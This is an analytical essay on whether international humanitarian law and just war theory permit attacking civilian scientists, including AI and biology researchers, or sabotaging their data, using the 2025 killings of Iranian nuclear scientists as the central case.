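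Under the guidance, an act must pass three tests. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack (the threshold of harm). The harm must result directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part (direct causation). The act's specific purpose must be to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other (belligerent nexus).

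Weapons research usually fails the test of direct causation. In the ICRC's view, the harm must follow in "one causal step", and scientific research and weapons design are normally too indirect, even though an army couldn't fight without them. Armies also need food and ammunition, but cooks and factory workers keep their protection from attack. A civilian who drives ammunition to troops firing at the front probably loses that protection, while one who drives the same ammunition from the factory to a port does not. Research would count as direct participation only if it were an integral part of a specific military operation.

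A footnote in the guidance has become important in the debate over Iran. It says that the experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, but that some had doubts about extreme cases in which a civilian's expertise was "of very exceptional and potentially decisive value" for the outcome of a war, as with nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. The footnote reports this disagreement but does not create an exception.

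Michael Schmitt, a law professor who took part in the meetings, thinks context matters more than the number of causal steps. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), published five days after Israel's opening strikes, he asks whether someone is an integral part of an uninterrupted process of defeating the enemy. The ICRC rejects this reasoning. It holds that someone who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop takes only an indirect part in hostilities, even if an unbroken chain of events leads from the workshop to the explosion. Experts with military experience strongly disagreed, because such bombs were then killing more coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon.

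To judge whether attacking a particular scientist is lawful, Schmitt would ask how advanced the weapons program is, how intensely people are working on it, whether the weapon could be delivered, and how much it would change the fighting. He would also ask whether the scientist works inside the program, how critical the work is, and whether the scientist knows its purpose. Schmitt said he didn't have enough facts to judge the June 2025 killings, but he leaned toward thinking they were lawful based on the information public at the time.

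That information included an assessment by US intelligence agencies that Iran was not actively pursuing a bomb, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). If the assessment was right, the answers to Schmitt's first two questions would count against an attack.

Israel's foreign ministry offers two legal grounds in JUSTICE for targeting the scientists. It says some belonged to Iran's armed forces, which would make them lawful targets whatever they were working on. It says others, who worked for the weapons organization SPND, took a direct part in hostilities. According to the ministry, they were using exceptional and necessary expertise to deploy nuclear weapons against Israel and so have a "pivotal effect" on the outcome of the conflict. This second argument closely follows the ICRC's footnote, but it treats a doubt that some experts raised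 as settled law.

Dumont and Budelmann reject the argument in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They found no confirmation that the scientists killed in 2025 belonged to the armed forces, although they accept that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, killed in 2020, had worked as a member of the armed forces or a similar body. In their view, the scientists killed in 2025 were civilians and killing them deliberately was a war crime. Their deaths could be lawful only if they were incidental to an attack on a military target, were not excessive compared with the military advantage, and happened despite all feasible precautions. A strike on an apartment intended to kill a scientist asleep inside would not meet those conditions.

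Dumont and Budelmann describe the more permissive American position as a minority view. It comes partly from the late Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer. Schmitt quotes Parks's rule of thumb that a civilian may be a lawful target if the government exempts that person from military service because their civilian job is worth more to the war. Parks had in mind scientists in key positions in a vital weapons program. Applied more widely, the rule would also cover many people who have nothing to do with weapons, such as the IT specialists whom Russia has exempted from the draft.

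On attacks against AI researchers, the ICRC's view is the safer guide. The doubt in its footnote concerns a single expert whose expertise might decide the outcome of a war, and few specialized AI programs could do that. AI agents or published methods might also replace much of the expert's work.

### Two invented researchers

Suppose two countries are at war. A civilian engineer at a software company is building a model that identifies targets in drone footage for one of the armies. A university biologist has published a protein-design model that anyone can download, and the same army's laboratory uses it in weapons research without telling her. The table shows how the three tests apply to both of them, and to the engineer again after she starts adjusting the model for particular raids.

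| | Engineer designing the model | Engineer adjusting it for tomorrow's raid | Biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is military harm likely? | Yes, if the model works | Yes | Perhaps, depending on what the army makes |
| Does the work cause it directly? | No for the ICRC, perhaps for Schmitt | Probably, for both | No |
| Is its purpose to help one side against the other? | Yes | Yes | No |

While the engineer is designing the model, she is in much the same legal position as someone designing a missile. The ICRC would consider her protected from attack. For Schmitt, the answer would depend on how close the model was to use and how much the army depended on her.

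But if she adjusts the model the night before a raid, her work resembles marking targets and analyzing tactical intelligence for the attacking forces, which the ICRC lists as examples of direct participation in hostilities. The enemy could lawfully attack her while she was doing it, although lawyers disagree about when such participation begins and ends. If the army made this her regular job, she might lose her protection at all times. Most of the ICRC's experts thought that contractors become members of the armed forces for this purpose once a state authorizes them to take a direct part in hostilities.

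The biologist keeps her protection however useful the army finds her model. Schmitt agrees that research doesn't make someone a target merely because it helps a weapons program, and that a person who is totally unaware of their role is not taking part in hostilities. If the army asked her to adapt the model for a weapon and she agreed, the purpose of her work would change. Her protection would then depend on the causation test, and the ICRC would probably still consider her protected. Being forced to help would not protect her, because both the ICRC and Schmitt consider the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind.

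An enemy may be able to lawfully attack the equipment even when it can't lawfully attack the people. A building is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The server room where a navy trains its sonar detector might qualify in wartime, but the civilian researchers inside would still count as civilians, as would a civilian driving an ammunition truck far from the front. The attacker would have to consider their likely deaths and take feasible precautions, such as striking when the building was empty.

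The rules are less clear for a university computing center that also does military work. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Israel reportedly treated Iran's nuclear sites as wholly military, so it didn't count damage to them as civilian harm. Critics say that parts of such sites, and many of the people in them, may be civilian. According to Just Security, civilian harm should include injury to civilian workers and damage to separate parts of a site that have no military use. If the same servers hold sonar recordings and cancer data, it may be impossible to separate the military part from the rest.

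### Is data an object?

The law of war protects civilian "objects", a term lawyers chose with buildings and vehicles in mind. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, does not count most data as objects. Most of its experts thought an object had to be "visible and tangible", according to *Military objectives* from CCDCOE, a cyber defense center linked to NATO. Others reply that people can alter and destroy data much like physical things.

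Governments also disagree about whether data are an object. In a presentation, Schmitt (2024) quotes Denmark as saying that data are not generally an object and Costa Rica as saying that civilian data are civilian objects. France mainly treats what Schmitt calls "content data" as an object. For "program data", it looks at the effect on the equipment that the program runs. A navy's sonar recordings are clearly content and its training code is clearly a program, but the weights of its trained detector don't fit easily into either category, because they store what the model learned from the recordings and also determine what the detector does.

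A related dispute is over what counts as an "attack". UNIDIR (2026), a UN research institute, describes two interpretations. Under the restrictive one, a cyber operation is an attack only if it causes physical harm. The expansive one also includes operations that stop a system from working, and it protects essential civilian data. Schmitt argues in *Wired Warfare 3.0* that these two disputes will determine how much protection civilians have from cyber operations.

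Neither dispute makes much difference to a secret navy archive. If its recordings count as objects, they are military objects, which an enemy may destroy in wartime. If they don't, the rule that protects civilian objects doesn't apply to them. Israel lists archives of nuclear weapons knowledge among its military targets, according to JUSTICE, though those archives were at least partly on paper.

The disputes matter much more for a public protein database. Under the restrictive interpretation, altering its records would not be an attack unless the change led to physical harm. Under Costa Rica's interpretation, the database would be protected like any other civilian object. States that protect only "essential" civilian data would have to decide whether research records qualify, or only records like those of hospitals and banks. Treating data as an object also has a drawback for scientists,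 because an enemy could argue that a shared database became a military target once an army's laboratory relied on it.

Schmitt suggests that states avoid some of these arguments by promising not to interfere with essential civilian services, whatever equipment or data those services use. If a hospital needed certain genetic records to test its patients, the promise would cover the records wherever they were stored. The ICRC favors stronger protection too, arguing in a blog post that overly restrictive interpretations of "attack" could defeat the purpose of the law. In July 2026, it warned a UN forum against cyber operations on critical civilian data, as Observatorio Global's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* reports.

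A person who tampers with military data may also lose legal protection. The ICRC's experts regarded computer attacks that cause military harm during a war as part of the hostilities, even when the attacker is far away. A civilian programmer who disabled the navy's detector in wartime could therefore become a lawful target, while the civilian who built it remained protected.

### Is a researcher morally liable to attack?

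In the ethics of war, a person is "liable to attack" if attacking them would not violate their rights because they are responsible for an unjust threat. Some philosophers think people whom the law treats as civilians can be liable in this sense.

In *Assassination*, a paper on the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, Meisels (2014) compares weapons scientists to munitions workers, whose status is uncertain. Munitions workers are civilians, but just war theory gives them and their factories less than absolute protection because they supply the means of fighting, as weapons scientists also do. Meisels concludes that some weapons scientists may be morally liable to direct harm, and that the law may accept their deaths as proportionate collateral damage. She also acknowledges powerful moral arguments against assassination.

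In some ways, the case that a scientist is morally liable to attack is stronger than the case against a factory worker. A lead researcher usually understands what the weapon is for, may have chosen the work over other good jobs, and can be much harder to replace. But a munitions worker makes shells that an army will fire in a war already under way, while the sonar researcher is developing a detector that may never work, and the war it is meant for may not happen. The comparison also supports bombing a factory more than it supports attacking the workers at home. The ICRC's experts agreed that even munitions workers are not themselves lawful targets.

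McMahan, writing about suspected terrorists rather than scientists, argues that someone who plans a murder can be liable to preventive killing before the attempt begins, because planning it wrongly raises the chance that an innocent person will die. If there will be no later opportunity to prevent the murder, it would be unfair to make the intended victim bear that risk. The killing must also be the best way to remove the threat, and the innocent lives it can be expected to save must substantially outweigh the expected harm to bystanders.

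A researcher's link to any future killing is much weaker than that of the murderer in this example, who needs only to carry out a plan. Before the sonar detector contributes to an unjust attack, engineers have to make it work, the navy has to deploy it, and a government has to decide to start a war. The researcher may reasonably expect the detector to protect ships from attack. If the navy's cause is just, its enemies have no grounds under McMahan's argument for killing anyone who helps it.

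Suppose the attackers have a 70% chance of choosing the right researcher, a 50% chance that the death would delay the detector by a year, and a 50% chance that the detector would otherwise have worked that year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the navy's government would have used it in an unjust attack that killed 10,000 people. Killing the researcher would then have about a one in 570 chance of preventing that attack, and would save 17.5 lives on average. If the chance of the unjust attack were 0.01% instead, the killing would save only 0.175 lives on average, less than the one life it takes. No intelligence agency can reliably tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.01% for a weapon that nobody has built.

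The higher estimate doesn't settle the question either. McMahan distinguishes killing someone who is liable to be killed from killing an innocent person as the lesser evil. Killing an innocent person needs a much stronger justification, because the victim keeps the right to life. It has to be necessary to prevent harms that are substantially greater, not just slightly greater on average. A one in 570 chance of preventing a war is weak evidence that a killing was necessary, especially if diplomacy, spying or moving the submarines might have reduced the danger.

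McMahan treats a person's earlier terrorism mainly as evidence of what they may do next. By the same reasoning, a scientist who worked on a weapon 20 years ago and now only teaches is not liable to preventive killing, although that history might make a mistaken attack on him more understandable. For the Iranian scientists who had worked on the long-closed Amad Plan, what they were doing in 2025 matters more than that earlier work, but outsiders know much less about it.

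McMahan argues that the law should not necessarily allow a killing even where it would be morally permissible, because states can abuse such permission with very bad results. He would normally require states to arrest suspected terrorists and prove their guilt, since a preventive killing is seldom urgent and may kill the wrong person. He would make exceptions only in unusual cases, such as when a foreign government is sheltering a very dangerous terrorist. Weapons researchers are usually out of reach of arrest too, but they have often committed no crime.

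### What is wrong with a list of names?

Soldiers normally attack an enemy's forces without caring who is there. Gross (2006), in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*, uses the term "named killing" for listing individuals and then killing them when the opportunity arises. Gross points to the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, which forbade declaring an enemy soldier an outlaw whom anyone might kill without trial. Soldiers on both sides may lawfully kill in battle, so they are not criminals. Putting a soldier on a list implies that he is guilty of something, which would require a trial.

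Gross allows one narrow exception, for fighters who don't wear uniforms. They can blend in with civilians, so an army may need a list of names to know who belongs to the enemy's forces. A name on the list then identifies someone as a fighter, as a uniform would, and doesn't imply guilt. Such killings must still be necessary, effective and proportionate.

Most researchers fall outside this exception. A civilian engineer wears no uniform because she isn't a soldier, and listing her for what she knows doesn't uncover a hidden military role. Gross's argument could apply to someone who secretly belonged to the armed forces, as Israel says some of the Iranian scientists did, but it requires evidence of membership, not just expertise.

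Gross also points out harms that the attackers may overlook. Israel relied on Palestinian informers to make such lists, and some of them cooperated because they needed money, medical care or travel permits, or had been threatened. Between September 2000 and January 2006, Israeli troops killed 204 people on the lists and 115 civilians. And if one side may kill people by name, the other side may do the same. Gross's example is the bomber pilot at home on leave, and the equivalent for AI would be the engineers in the attacker's own laboratories.

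A state has an even weaker case for killing researchers before a weapon exists than for killing fighters who don't wear uniforms. Those fighters already belong to a force at war, while the researchers may be preparing for a war that never begins.

### Can killing one person be better than a war?

*Just assassinations* (Aloyo, 2013) argues that just war theory sometimes permits and even requires assassination. In Aloyo's view, a state should choose assassination over war or broad economic sanctions if killing a politically powerful person would avert a serious, unjust threat and severely harm fewer innocent people. Applied to a weapons program, this seems to mean that one death is better than thousands.

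But Aloyo's argument is about people with political power who are to blame for the threat. A government minister can order a program to stop, which a researcher usually can't do, and can appoint a new lead engineer if the current one dies. Aloyo's reasoning therefore applies more to the people who decide to build and use a weapon than to those who design it.

The comparison also assumes that war is one of the acceptable options. Garren argues that a state may not use violence as the milder alternative to a war it has no right to fight. Capturing a man is better than killing him, but this doesn't justify capturing someone who has done nothing wrong. If a rival's AI program gives no just cause for war, avoiding thousands of deaths in a hypothetical war can't justify killing one of its researchers.

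The philosopher Michael Walzer would allow force short of war under looser rules, at least against a brutal regime that has acted aggressively before and may do so again. Garren replies that rivals routinely see each other that way. He also warns that if fear of a future weapon is enough to justify killing a nuclear scientist, it might also justify killing the scientist's family, the builders of the laboratory, or a student who plans to enter the field. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig raised the same worry about physics students after the June 2025 strikes, according to Arab News. A defender of the killings could limit the justification to people with a central role in building a weapon, but deciding who they are depends on secret intelligence that outsiders can't check.

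Garren accepts that a civilian scientist can sometimes be a legitimate target in a just war, and gives Robert Oppenheimer as an example. His test is whether the scientist is actively building a weapon that their country intends to use and probably will use. A biologist studying a dangerous disease that someone else could turn into a weapon would not meet this test. A state may watch the biologist and take other peaceful precautions, but may not kill them. The same limit would apply to someone who builds a protein-design model.

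Killing researchers has not always replaced a war. Israel's killings in June 2025 took place during a bombing campaign, so to defend them as the lesser harm, Israel would have to show that they made the campaign shorter or less destructive, or a later war less likely.

### Is it better to corrupt data?

Corrupting a program's data or code doesn't require killing anyone, which is a strong moral reason to prefer it. If it would delay the program as much as a killing would, the killing is unnecessary and fails McMahan's test.

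McMahan describes how a person can be liable to harm only up to a certain amount, and so to a smaller harm but not to death. A researcher who knowingly worked on a weapon for an unjust war might have no complaint about losing a year's work, even if it would be wrong to kill her. This makes preventive sabotage of data easier to justify than preventive killing when the threat is uncertain. Garren rules out both cyberattacks and assassinations unless an attack has occurred or is imminent. That rule seems too strict for a small, reversible change to a military file, which does far less harm than an airstrike.

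Sabotage is harder to justify when other people rely on the data. In a hypothetical case, saboteurs alter a public database of genetic changes to mislead a rival's biology program, but hospitals use the same database to judge who is at high risk of breast cancer. If the false records cause one wrong "low risk" result in every 10,000 tests and 500,000 people are tested, 50 of them will be falsely reassured. Some may skip the extra screening that would have caught a cancer early.

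Killing the rival's lead researcher might cause fewer deaths than corrupting a shared medical database. That wouldn't make the killing right; it would show only that corrupting the database can be as bad as an assassination, or worse. The patients have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm, and they can't protect themselves from an error nobody has told them about. Many philosophers think it is worse to kill an innocent person deliberately than to cause a death as a side effect, and McMahan notes that a deliberate killing needs a stronger justification. Even so, saboteurs who could foresee that patients would suffer need a very good reason to go ahead.

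The sabotage may harm other scientists too. A team that unknowingly used the false records could spend years on a drug that doesn't work, or test it on volunteers. The attackers could warn everyone, but this would alert the rival, so they have a reason to keep quiet while the sabotage is useful.

Tampering with a closed military archive puts fewer outsiders at risk, but it can still harm some. A sonar detector trained on corrupted labels might mistake a fishing boat for a submarine, and the navy might fire on the boat. Sabotage that keeps a detector from ever working is therefore easier to justify than sabotage that makes it give wrong answers in use. Keeping the detector from working also does less harm if the attackers were wrong about the program's purpose.

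### Open science

Attacks on researchers can harm science outside the program they are meant to stop. Two of the Iranians killed in 2010, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, had represented their country at SESAME, a research center in Jordan that uses intense beams of X-rays and other light. Qaiumzadeh describes it as the only scientific project in the Middle East on which Iran and Israel work together. The killings removed two people from one of the few places where scientists from both countries could meet.

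Qaiumzadeh fears that young researchers will avoid important fields and that international collaboration will suffer. He asks what would then stop rivals from killing AI researchers in Silicon Valley or quantum physicists in Beijing. Israel's ambassador to France gave one answer when he said, according to Arab News, that Israel had killed the scientists for helping to make a nuclear weapon and not for knowing physics. The distinction is important, but it reassures other scientists only if they trust a foreign intelligence agency to apply it correctly. Qaiumzadeh wants scientific organizations to condemn the killings, support independent investigations and press for explicit protection of scientists and universities in war. Condemnation alone would probably not deter a government that believed its survival was at stake, but an investigation could make it harder to pass off a mistake as a success.

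Corrupted data could also make science less open. After one serious case of poisoning, the managers of a public database might restrict who can submit records, and laboratories might stop sharing theirs. Some checks on submissions would be useful even without the threat of sabotage. But if the records became private, poorer universities would lose the most because they can't easily collect their own data.

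One of Schmitt's arguments is also weaker for openly published AI models. He would treat doubtful cases as direct participation in hostilities, partly because this gives civilians a reason to avoid involvement in the fighting. A munitions expert can avoid it by refusing a job at a weapons laboratory, but a biologist can't stop an army from downloading a protein model she has published, so she could avoid involvement only by publishing nothing.
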